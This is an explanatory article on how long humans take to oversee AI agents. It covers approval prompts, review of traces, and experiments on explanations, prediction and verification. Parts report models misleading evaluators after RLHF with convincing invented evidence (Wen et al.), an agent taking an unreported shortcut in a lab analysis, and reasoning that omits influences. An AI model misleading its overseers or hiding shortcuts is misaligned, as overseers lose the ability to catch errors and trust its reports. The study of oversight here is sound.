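# Measuring the human time cost of overseeing an AI agent's actions

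## What is being timed when a person oversees an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files or using a web browser. Because an agent changes things as well as producing text, a person, called the overseer, usually approves, watches or reviews what it does. Oversight time is the human minutes spent understanding, checking and deciding about the agent's actions, excluding time when nobody is attending.

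People hand work to agents largely to save time, but an agent can act faster than a person can read what it did. If checking the work takes as long as doing it by hand, the person saves no time, but if nobody checks, mistakes go uncorrected. The first question is therefore how many minutes oversight takes. Other open questions are how reliably anyone can measure those minutes, how the total grows as agents get faster and one person runs several of them, and which forms of oversight are feasible given the answers. Much of the evidence comes from software development, where agents are widely used and researchers can test whether the finished code is correct.

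### One session with a coding agent

A user might ask Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to fix some failing tests (tests are small programs that check whether code produces the right output). Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists six steps that could follow: run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Many requests take more steps. For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. The developers' 229,000 prompts led to about 2 million tool calls (actions by the agent), or roughly nine per prompt, and the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds.

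Depending on the settings, the agent may stop before an action and ask the overseer to approve or refuse it. This request is called a permission prompt. In Claude Code's Manual mode, prompts appear before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. In the six-step example, there could be prompts at the first test run, the edit and the second test run, unless the user has added the test command to a list of allowed commands.

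While the agent works, Claude Code saves each message, action and result to a file. The trace is the part of this record that the overseer sees. It includes the agent's steps, reasoning text and results, though the contents vary by product. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), the trace of an agent that operates a web browser includes the planned steps, descriptions of the actions and the reasons for them, summaries, citations and screenshots. The session ends with the finished result, here a set of edited files and a message that the tests now pass.

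Code can pass its tests and still be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, and in two of the six the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks did not catch. One of these tasks, Billing, required a function that adds up a member's approved charges, subtracts refunds and leaves out cancellations. The faulty version ignored refunds. To find the fault, a participant had to read the code closely or test a case that would expose it, such as a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

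### Three arrangements of oversight

An overseer can approve each action before it runs, watch the agent live, or review the work afterwards. Researchers categorize oversight slightly differently. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) treats approval as a kind of live monitoring and adds "steering", which means configuring and instructing an agent before it starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an interview study of 17 developers, splits that preparation into setting limits and drafting a plan with the agent. The developers spent time on preparation partly to reduce repairs later. Most preparation falls outside oversight time as defined above because there are no actions to check yet.

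When a person approves an agent's actions, the time they spend is split into short periods throughout the run. Reading one prompt may take a few seconds, but judging it well requires more than reading it. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), an effective approver has to assess each decision as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the agent's plan, its current state and what it has already done. Someone who has turned to other work must catch up on all of that before answering. The interruptions are also a burden. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), and one complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of being faster.

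Live watching takes the overseer's full attention for as long as the agent runs, and the overseer has to read at the agent's pace. But the overseer can stop a mistake before the agent builds on it. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched this way. They glanced at the log or waited for the result, and the researchers suspect this was because they gave their agents small jobs that finished quickly.

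An overseer who reviews an agent's work afterwards can schedule the review as a single block of time, and its length depends mostly on how much there is to read. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that had to name the two US cities farthest apart from west to east among those where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. Reading it all at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, though the answer fits on one line. An overseer can save time by checking only the answer or the changed files. But each fix can require another full review. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after asking an agent for a fix, they felt they had to review all the code again because the agent might have changed other places too.

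Review also comes too late for some actions. Claude Code can restore edited files to an earlier state, but it cannot undo a change to a remote database. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, points out that if an agent asks the overseer only after doing something irreversible, it has notified them but given them no control over the action.

In practice, people mix these arrangements. Salerno and colleagues also ran a survey. Of the respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect an agent while it works, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end, so at least a fifth do both. Software settings also affect when a person reviews actions, and whether they do so at all. One Claude Code mode allows file edits without a prompt and leaves them for later review. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode,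 a second AI model reviews actions in the person's place.

### The parts of oversight time

Whatever the arrangement, the overseer spends time on several different activities. The Billing task shows what these activities are and how much of each a computer log would record.

| Part | In the Billing task | What a log can record |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Realising that the code needs a closer look | At most, the delay before the next action |
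| Reading | Going through the task description and the code | Open files, scrolling, gaps in typing |
| Building an understanding | Working out how the code treats a refund | Almost nothing that differs from reading |
| Checking against outside evidence | Running a charge with an equal refund and expecting zero | The test, its time and its output |
| Deciding | Concluding that the total is wrong, or accepting it | The click or message that follows |
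| Correcting | Changing the refund rule and testing again | Edits, new requests, repeated tests |

"Outside evidence" means the written requirements, a source document, or a test that the overseer has thought through, rather than the agent's own account of its work. Asking the same agent to check its code looks like verification in a log, but it may involve no independent judgment about where the code could fail.

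The parts overlap, and people go back and forth between them, but they are worth separating because a person can succeed at one and fail at the next. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues made 71 attempts at tasks with a hidden fault. In 35 attempts, they ran a test or produced other evidence that could reveal the fault, and in five of those they looked at the evidence but did not recognise what it meant.

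A clock shows when a task began and ended, and a log adds clicks, commands and edits, but neither captures much of the reading and thinking. In the same study, participants who fixed a hidden fault spent 62.2% of the task without typing, against 42.5% for those who missed it, so a researcher who counted only active input would leave out some of the most important minutes. Counting every minute without input would include too much, since one person in the researchers' preliminary interviews described scrolling through YouTube while the agent worked in the background. Baumann and colleagues also warn that their logged session times leave out the coding that users did before and after a session.

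Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, divides the time a person spends on an AI-assisted task into specifying it, waiting, checking the draft and repairing it. Waiting doesn't count as oversight time if the person is doing something else. Repair is part of the time needed to keep an agent's work sound, but a "review time" that includes it is not directly comparable with one that stops at the person's decision, because it covers more work.

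### Why a time needs an error rate beside it

Lijo offers a thought experiment about two analysts who each get the same AI draft of a one-page brief, with figures taken from three companies' filings. Producing the brief by hand takes 90 minutes. One analyst compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in 6. The quick analyst has saved 84 minutes and the careful one 56, but the quick analyst's brief still has two wrong figures, and whoever finds them later will have to spend time fixing them. The two times aren't directly comparable because only the longer one includes checking and correcting the figures.

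Three terms describe what a person achieves in the time they spend overseeing an agent. All three depend on verification, which means deciding whether an output or action is correct or acceptable.

The detection rate is the share of faulty or dangerous items that the overseer catches. In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands placed in their permission prompts. A detection rate should be reported with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items that the overseer rejects, because someone who refused everything would catch every faulty one.

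An escaped error is a fault that remains after the overseer has finished checking. The number of escaped errors depends on the agent as well as the overseer. Suppose 10 in every 100 drafts are faulty and the overseer catches and fixes 39% of the faults, the overall rate Dissanayake and colleagues found for hidden faults. About six faulty drafts then get through. If the agent's error rate falls to 1 in 100, the same overseer lets through fewer than one. Counting escaped errors requires someone other than the overseer who knows the right answer, either a researcher who planted the fault or an independent auditor who examines the finished work.

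Over-reliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong. It is the most obvious way for an error to go uncorrected, but not the only one. In four attempts in the programming study, participants recognised the fault but failed to repair it.

The same study provides measured times for comparison with the two analysts. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. These times cover the whole task, including fixing any fault that was found, so they do not prove that five more minutes of checking would have caught the faults that participants missed.

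Spending a long time on a check doesn't guarantee a good one either. On Billing, participants took 6.1 minutes on average, and nine of twelve caught the fault. They took longer, 8.7 minutes on average, on a task about merging overlapping class times, but only one of twelve noticed that the code also merged classes that ran back to back.

### Predicting a model and verifying one output

Developers give overseers explanations in the hope of making oversight quicker. An explanation may be the agent's reasoning text, a summary of its steps, or a display of which parts of the input affected the answer. Explanations could help in two ways, which experiments need to test separately.

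Simulatability is how well a person can predict what a model will output on a given input. It is separate from verification, which is checking the output at hand, and a person can do either without the other. Someone who knew a coding model's habits might correctly predict that its code would ignore refunds, even if they had misread the requirements and thought the code was fine. Someone who knew nothing about the model could still expose the fault by testing the code with one charge and one refund.

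Learning a model's habits takes a while, but a person can use that knowledge on many later tasks, at least until the model changes. Verification takes time whenever it is done. A developer who skips a check because the agent usually gets that sort of job right is relying on a prediction.

Passi and Singh observed a case in a biology laboratory that shows why an overseer may want to check both an agent's result and how the agent reached it. The researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to compute an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the final numbers fell within the accepted range, and someone checking only the numbers would have accepted them. The team found the shortcut only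 by going back over how the agent had reached its result. They could then expect the same procedure to give a wrong answer on another recording if the fly it used was less typical.

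## Experiments on whether explanations help people predict a model

A team that expects an agent's shortcut to fail on the next recording is predicting the agent's behavior. Before agents came into wide use, researchers tested whether explanations of a model's outputs improve its simulatability, or how well people can predict it. They mostly used classifiers, models that sort inputs into a few categories (film reviews into positive and negative, for example). Most of the experiments measured only accuracy. The two that published response times used short sets of rules that the researchers had written by hand.

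### How a simulatability test works

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used a four-step test. Participants first studied 16 examples, each with the correct answer and the model's output. They then predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples. After that, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. The change in accuracy between the two rounds of predictions is the estimated effect of the explanations, though it may include some benefit from seeing the examples twice.

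In forward simulation, the participant predicts what the model will do with a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees one input and the model's output on it, then predicts what the model would do with an edited version of that input. In a forward test of a coding agent, someone who has watched ten sessions might be asked to predict whether the agent will run the tests before it edits anything on a new job. In a counterfactual test, someone who has just seen the agent delete a temporary file might be asked whether it would also have deleted the file from a folder that other people use.

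An explanation can invalidate the test by giving away the answer. LIME, one of the methods Hase and Bansal tried, lists the words or features that pushed the model towards its output, with a weight for each, and displays the model's predicted probability. A participant who sees this beside the input whose output they are supposed to predict can read the answer off the probability. They would score high, but the score would not measure whether they could predict the model on an input without an explanation. Three earlier studies had used the same items for explanation and prediction. Hase and Bansal used different items for each in the forward test, and in the counterfactual test they explained only the original input, not the edited one.

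A participant can also score well by ignoring the model and giving the correct answer, because a good model is usually right. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs on which the model was wrong half the time.

### Seconds per line of explanation

The clearest timings come from two studies by largely the same team at Harvard and Google. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues recruited 600 people online and gave them rules about the tastes or medical treatments of fictional aliens. A rule might say that an alien is sad on rainy weekends, and another that a sad alien wants vegetables along with candy or spices. Using aliens kept participants from relying on what they already knew. Each participant saw the rules, the alien's situation and a recommendation, and decided whether the recommendation followed from the rules.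 Narayanan and colleagues call this verification, but it is narrower than checking an agent's work, since a recommendation can follow from the rules and still be bad.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, repeated the experiment with 900 recruits and added two questions. Participants predicted a recommendation themselves in one, and in the other judged whether a change in the alien's situation would alter the verdict on a recommendation. In both studies, response time was measured from when the question appeared to when the participant submitted an answer, and only the times of correct answers were analysed. The table gives the estimated extra seconds for each addition to the rules.

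| Addition to the rules | 2018, food | 2018, medicine | 2019, food | 2019, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each line's output | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts took the most time in every column. Participants were also slower when the rules named a concept and defined it on its own line than when the definition was written out wherever it applied. Writing it out saved 12 to 15 seconds in the earlier study and 8 to 13 in the later one, which surprised both sets of researchers. This gives designers of agent traces a reason to be wary of summaries that are short because they introduce new labels.

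The figures for length are much less stable. Going from two lines to ten would add 26 to 30 seconds by the 2018 estimates but only 8 to 9 seconds by the 2019 estimates, although the materials were nearly the same. Part of the gap may arise because Lage and colleagues averaged over three kinds of question. Either way, these experiments don't support using a fixed number of seconds per line to estimate how long it takes to review an agent's trace.

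Participants in the 2019 study answered prediction questions fastest. Verifying a recommendation took an estimated 4 to 16 seconds longer than prediction, and judging the effect of a change took 9 to 21 seconds longer. Lage and colleagues suggest that verification was slower because people made the prediction first and then compared it with what was on the screen. Lack of practice could also have slowed verification, because it came first in each set of three questions. Questions about a change came last, so lack of practice can't explain why they were slow.

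Longer and more complicated rules had little effect on accuracy in either study. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so they took longer on harder rules. When Lage and colleagues tried time limits in pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply. An overseer who has to keep up with an agent is also under time pressure, so their situation is closer to the pilots than to the main experiment.

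Neither study had a group that worked without the rules, because participants would have had no way to answer without them. The timings therefore measure how long people take to use an explanation and can't show whether an explanation saves time.

### Transparent models and highlighted words

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people can predict a model better when they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. The simplest version used weights of $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000, so it would price a one-bathroom apartment of 925 square feet at $1,015,000. Another version used eight features instead of two. All participants saw the same prices from the model, but only some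 saw the weights.

In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's price before seeing it. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed most accurately. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. In a pilot for a later experiment, people who had seen the two-feature weights estimated prices themselves before seeing the model's, and their estimates were unusually close to the model's. They had probably memorised the weights from earlier examples. So people can learn to predict a model, at least when its calculation is this simple.

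The model priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at about $1.5 million, far too high, because it added the full value of every bathroom. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than those who couldn't. The difference disappeared when participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and also when a message pointed out the unusual layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted participants from the apartment itself. They measured errors in dollars and didn't report response times, so it is unclear whether participants who saw the eight weights took longer to make their less accurate estimates.

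Hase and Bansal worked with neural networks, whose calculations are too complicated to display in this way. Their 32 participants, students with some training in computer science or statistics, completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses. Before seeing explanations, they predicted the model's output correctly about 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% of the time on a table of personal data used to classify incomes. Only two of the five kinds of explanation tested produced clear gains. LIME added 11 percentage points on the income table, and a method that displays a similar known case added about 10 points in counterfactual tests.

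Even those two results need some caution, because the study made twenty such comparisons and chance alone would produce about one result that strong. The other estimates had margins of error of roughly 8 to 13 points, so the study may have missed some explanations that helped or harmed. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not indicate whether they would go on to predict correctly.

Hase and Bansal let people read at their own pace. They had some record of completion times, since they dropped one participant for finishing implausibly fast, but they reported only accuracy. They point out that a study could give people the same reading time for each kind of explanation instead of the same number of examples. That comparison would be more useful to a busy overseer, who could look at twice as many examples instead of reading an explanation that takes twice as long.

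Some of their participants had trouble remembering what they had learned when they had to make predictions. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tried to make learning easier. Their 173 participants worked with models that label hotel reviews as genuine or fake, and a test review followed every two training reviews. Participants guessed the model's label and then edited the review to make the model less confident, watching its output change as they typed. During training, some groups also saw highlights on the words that mattered most to the model. The test reviews had no highlights, so participants couldn't use them to guess the label.

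None of the explanations clearly improved prediction. One model was linear, meaning it adds up a weight for each word, and researchers usually consider such models easy to interpret. People who had seen its weights predicted its label correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who hadn't and 50% for a coin flip. This fits with the apartment study, since a person can add up two features in their head but not every word in a review.

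The editing task gave a more encouraging result. One group saw highlights and a list of telltale words for a neural network called BERT, both taken from a simpler model trained to imitate it. In the test phase, without this help, their edits flipped BERT's label on 31.6% of reviews, compared with 12.4% for the group that had no explanations. They were no better at predicting the label, so they had learned some of what influences the model but not how those influences combine. Such partial knowledge might help an overseer, for instance to recognize the kinds of request that tend to make an agent go wrong.

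Each participant spent 90 minutes on 30 reviews, or three minutes per review including the editing. Even after this practice with immediate feedback, participants were barely better than chance at predicting a linear model. Arora and colleagues didn't compare the groups' times.

### Explanations in plain language

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a list of weights. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such explanations help readers predict the model's other answers correctly. For example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it was, it answered no.

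The researchers had language models write up to ten related questions for each explanation. Human annotators then decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied. On yes-or-no questions, the implied answer matched the model's real one about 80% of the time. That figure excludes the roughly 41% of questions for which the explanation implied no answer. Out of 100 related questions, an explanation would lead to roughly 47 right predictions, 12 wrong ones and 41 cases with no prediction. The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how many of the right predictions people would have made anyway. It also didn't measure how long the annotators took.

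Annotators also rated how plausible each explanation was, and these ratings had almost no correlation with how well the explanation predicted the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly separates an explanation's plausibility and usefulness from its faithfulness, which is how closely it reflects the way the model reached its output. A readable and persuasive explanation can still misdescribe the model's decision.

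In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions after seeing its answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. Some explanations were step-by-step reasoning that the model wrote before answering, and others were justifications it wrote afterwards. With the explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

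The volunteers' notes suggest why the gain was small. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the new question, but did little when the new question changed a condition they hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a convincing but irrelevant detail led a volunteer to abandon a correct guess. Hong and Roth call the improvement modest and acknowledge that the sample was too small to measure small effects well. They, too, reported no response times.

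Many models newer than GPT-4 (2023) write a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) compares this reasoning with the final answers for models from several developers, and finds that the reasoning often acknowledges influences on the model that the answer leaves out. Someone who reads only the answer therefore misses clues about what would change it. The study does not show whether reading the reasoning would help people predict the model better, or how many minutes the extra reading would take.

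### Models standing in for human readers

Collecting human predictions takes a lot of work. Chen and colleagues needed several related questions for each explanation and three annotators for each question, and the annotators had to pass an exam first. The researchers therefore tested whether GPT-4 could replace the annotators, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the yes-or-no questions, people agreed with each other at 0.50 and with GPT-4 at 0.49. On a second task, choosing the better of two replies, people agreed with each other at only 0.27 and with GPT-4 at 0.30. The researchers kept human annotators for the yes-or-no questions and used GPT-4 for the replies, although people agreed so little on the replies that matching their level of agreement was a low standard.

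Hong and Roth's results are a reason for caution about relying on such substitutes. Across the models they studied, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model judge by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15, but raised the accuracy of human volunteers by only 2. Scoring may account for some of the difference, since the model judges could apparently decline to guess when they had no explanation. But on the questions that people also answered, the model judge's prediction matched the human's only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

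A model standing in for a person can't be used to measure how long people take, even if it always gives the same answers as a person. The model's processing speed depends on its size and hardware. A person slows down at an unfamiliar concept, rereads a line, forgets earlier examples and gets tired. Two people can also reach the same answer when one takes ten seconds and the other takes two minutes. Researchers could train a model to estimate reading times, but they would first need timings from human readers.

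### From a classifier's label to an agent's next action

Of these studies, only the one by Lage and colleagues timed people while they predicted an output, and those people could see the complete rules. They took longer when the explanations were more complicated. None of the studies measured how long people take to learn a model well enough to predict it without help, or whether people who have seen explanations predict faster than people who haven't.

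An agent's next action is also harder to predict than a classifier's label, because a coding agent can write almost any command, while most of the tests offered two possible outputs. Chen and colleagues left open-ended outputs to future work because many different outputs can fit the same explanation, so it is hard to define a correct prediction. But an overseer may not need to predict the exact command. The existing tests could cover yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent will stay inside the project folder.

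An agent also chooses each step partly from the results of earlier ones, which the overseer may not have read, whereas a classifier's whole input is on the screen. Errors also accumulate, so someone who predicted each action correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get ten in a row right only about 11% of the time.

However, an agent's reasoning text often states its next action. A simulatability test would count this as a leak, but it helps an overseer, who can read in a few seconds that the agent is about to delete some old logs. The text covers only that one action, and is useful only if the agent does what it describes. It doesn't show how the agent would treat similar files in a shared folder, so the overseer would have to make a counterfactual prediction before leaving the agent alone there. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations made people much more confident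 in such predictions but hardly more accurate.

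## Experiments on whether explanations help people check an answer

An overseer usually sees the agent's output and has to decide whether to accept it, so the task is verification rather than prediction. Experiments on verification typically compare people who work alone, people who see an AI's answer, and people who see the answer with an explanation. The researchers know the correct answers, so they can score each group's accuracy. They can also time each decision, though many don't.

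Average accuracy can hide how well people check an AI's answers. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 questions. Someone who accepts every answer scores 80% but detects none of the errors. Someone who corrects 15 of the 20 wrong answers but rejects 15 of the right ones also scores 80%, with a detection rate of 75%. The most useful studies therefore report accuracy separately for the questions the AI got right and the ones it got wrong.

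### An AI about as accurate as the people it advises

In many early studies the AI was much more accurate than the participants. An explanation could then raise participants' scores just by persuading them to agree with the AI more often, though the AI alone would have scored even higher. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by choosing questions that people and the AI answered about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online and screened them. Those who passed either sorted 50 reviews of beers or books into positive and negative, or answered 20 logic questions of the kind used in US law school admissions.

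One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's answer and its confidence, the probability it gave that the answer was right. The remaining groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted phrases in the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not clearly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes there were easy for people to see.

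Participants took about 17 seconds per review and about a minute per logic question, but Bansal and colleagues didn't test whether explanations changed those times. Some participants said they used the highlights to read faster. This is risky because a review can open with praise and end in disappointment, and a reader who stops at a highlighted opening will miss the ending.

### Reading an explanation or reading the evidence

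Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured how long 80 participants took to judge whether claims were true. Each participant judged 20 claims with no time limit. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify, such as "Only one spacecraft has visited the planet and Neptune has more than 13 moons." Some participants saw only the claim, some also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and some also saw a short ChatGPT explanation that said whether the claim was true and why. The model was GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so its error rate does not apply to current models.

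People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. Explanations raised this to 74% and passages to 73%, but reading an explanation took an average of 1.01 minutes per claim, compared with 2.53 for the passages. However, these averages combine results that differ greatly.

| What participants saw with the claim | Minutes per claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
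|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 1.0 | 87% | 35% |
| Ten passages | 2.5 | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation and passages | 2.7 | 87% | 43% |

With no help, people were right on 49% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, so a wrong explanation was worse than no information. People given explanations spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, which suggests they weren't noticing a problem and slowing down. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so someone who just copied them would have scored slightly higher than the people who spent a minute on each claim.

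The equal averages also depend on how often the model is right, because a more accurate model raises the average score even if people get no better at checking. If the accuracies in the table stayed the same, explanations and passages would give equal averages when the model was right about 70% of the time. If the model was right 95% of the time, people would average 84% with explanations and 78% with passages, but those shown explanations would still misjudge 65% of the claims the model got wrong.

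Si and colleagues tried two remedies. The first showed people ChatGPT's best case for the claim beside its best case against it. Accuracy rose to 56% where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it was right, because people had to choose between two convincing arguments. The second gave people both the explanation and the passages, linked by citations. People took slightly longer than with the passages alone and did no better overall.

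Participants who saw only an explanation could still catch some errors. One explanation listed facts that supported a claim about the judge Charles Evans Hughes but labeled the claim false, and participants noticed the contradiction. Another wrongly ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins, and participants would have needed an outside source to learn that he ranked fifth.

### When checking costs less than redoing the work

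Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) offer a general account of these results. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer, and that verifying must take less effort than solving the problem again. Their main example is a maze, where finding a route to the exit can take a long search, but anyone can follow a route the AI has drawn and see whether it crosses a wall. By contrast, highlighting the words that led a model to call a film review positive shows how the model reached its answer, but the reader still has to read the review to check it.

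The format of an explanation matters less than what the reader can conclude from it. For example, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can settle where Albert Einstein was born. In Fok and Weld's view, an explanation doesn't have to be faithful either. A justification the model made up afterwards can still help, as long as the reader can check it. Faithfulness matters more for predicting the model's behavior on other inputs.

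Let *d* be the time needed to do the task unaided, *c* the time needed to check the AI's answer with its explanation, and *p* the chance that the AI is right. If checks are perfect and the person does the task unaided whenever an answer fails, the average time is *c* + (1 − *p*)*d*, so checking saves time on average only when *c* is less than *pd*. For a maze that takes four minutes to solve and an AI that is right 80% of the time, a check has to take less than 3.2 minutes.

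Explanations can therefore improve accuracy without saving time. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies images with 80% accuracy and gets help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. The person accepts the correct 10% and classifies the rest alone, which raises their accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. They save time only if checking the AI's answer takes less than a tenth as long as classifying an image.

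Errors in explanations make checking slower and less reliable. An AI can give a believable reason for a wrong answer, which the person may then accept. It can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and someone who spots the bad reason still has to solve the problem, so the explanation has saved no time. Some explanations can confirm an answer but can't refute one. For example, a valid route proves that a maze has an exit, but a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that it has none. To check which of three exits is nearest, the person would need to see the shortest route to each, not just a valid route to one.

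Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five cases where they judged that it did, people and the AI together beat either alone. In three of the other 24, the combination also beat both, but it did equally well without explanations. The pattern fits the argument, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted them, and five successes is a small number. A stronger test would vary how much effort checking takes and see whether people's behavior changes.

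### Changing the cost and the stakes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test, run in five studies with 731 participants. People had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was normally right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could find the error.

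The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in large mazes but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. This is what we would expect if over-reliance depends on the effort of checking, because a route saves little effort on a maze that people can solve at a glance. It also shows that an explanation can make an answer fully checkable without clearly reducing over-reliance.

In the second study, the researchers gave the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"). The list took more effort to match to the maze, and people accepted more wrong answers than with the highlighted route. In the third study, the highlight turned blue after the route crossed a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong answer, though it had only 15 people.

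People also accepted fewer of the AI's errors when a correct answer earned a bonus of 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people over-rely on AI partly by choice, weighing the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. In the last study, participants could give up part of their reward for an explanation. They gave up more for explanations that highlighted the route than for written ones, and more on medium mazes than on small ones.

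These results support Fok and Weld, with the addition that people need a reason to check an answer as well as an easy way to do it. Mazes are an unusually favorable case, however, because the simulated AI's explanations always exposed its mistakes. A language model can give a wrong answer with a fluent argument that contains no obvious error. Vasconcelos and colleagues also mainly measured over-reliance and did not compare how long people took with and without explanations.

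### Convincing errors under a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model's errors become more convincing but people have no more time to check them. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that rewards outputs people are likely to approve of. In one task, evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and its supporting argument against a passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far too much to read closely in that time. In the other task, evaluators had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

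The training barely improved the models' correctness but made their errors harder to catch. Among outputs that were wrong both before and after training, the share that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

Less effort by the evaluators can't explain the change. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the models' training. On programs, they spent slightly longer after the training, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. But the faulty programs were now harder to read and tended to pass those tests. The trained models also defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence.

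Wen and colleagues used small models, with about seven billion parameters, that are now several generations old, so their percentages are weak evidence about current models. When they rewarded a model for correctness instead, it misled people far less often. The experiment still shows that a fixed number of minutes per item doesn't guarantee a fixed detection rate. If a company sets a review time by testing it on one model, reviewers given the same time may catch fewer errors from the next model.

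### Results across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they expressed differences in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Explanations made no significant difference, and neither did showing the AI's confidence.

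Whether the people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. Human-AI combinations beat the better partner by 0.46 when people were more accurate than the AI, and fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. In one set of experiments with the same setup, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%.

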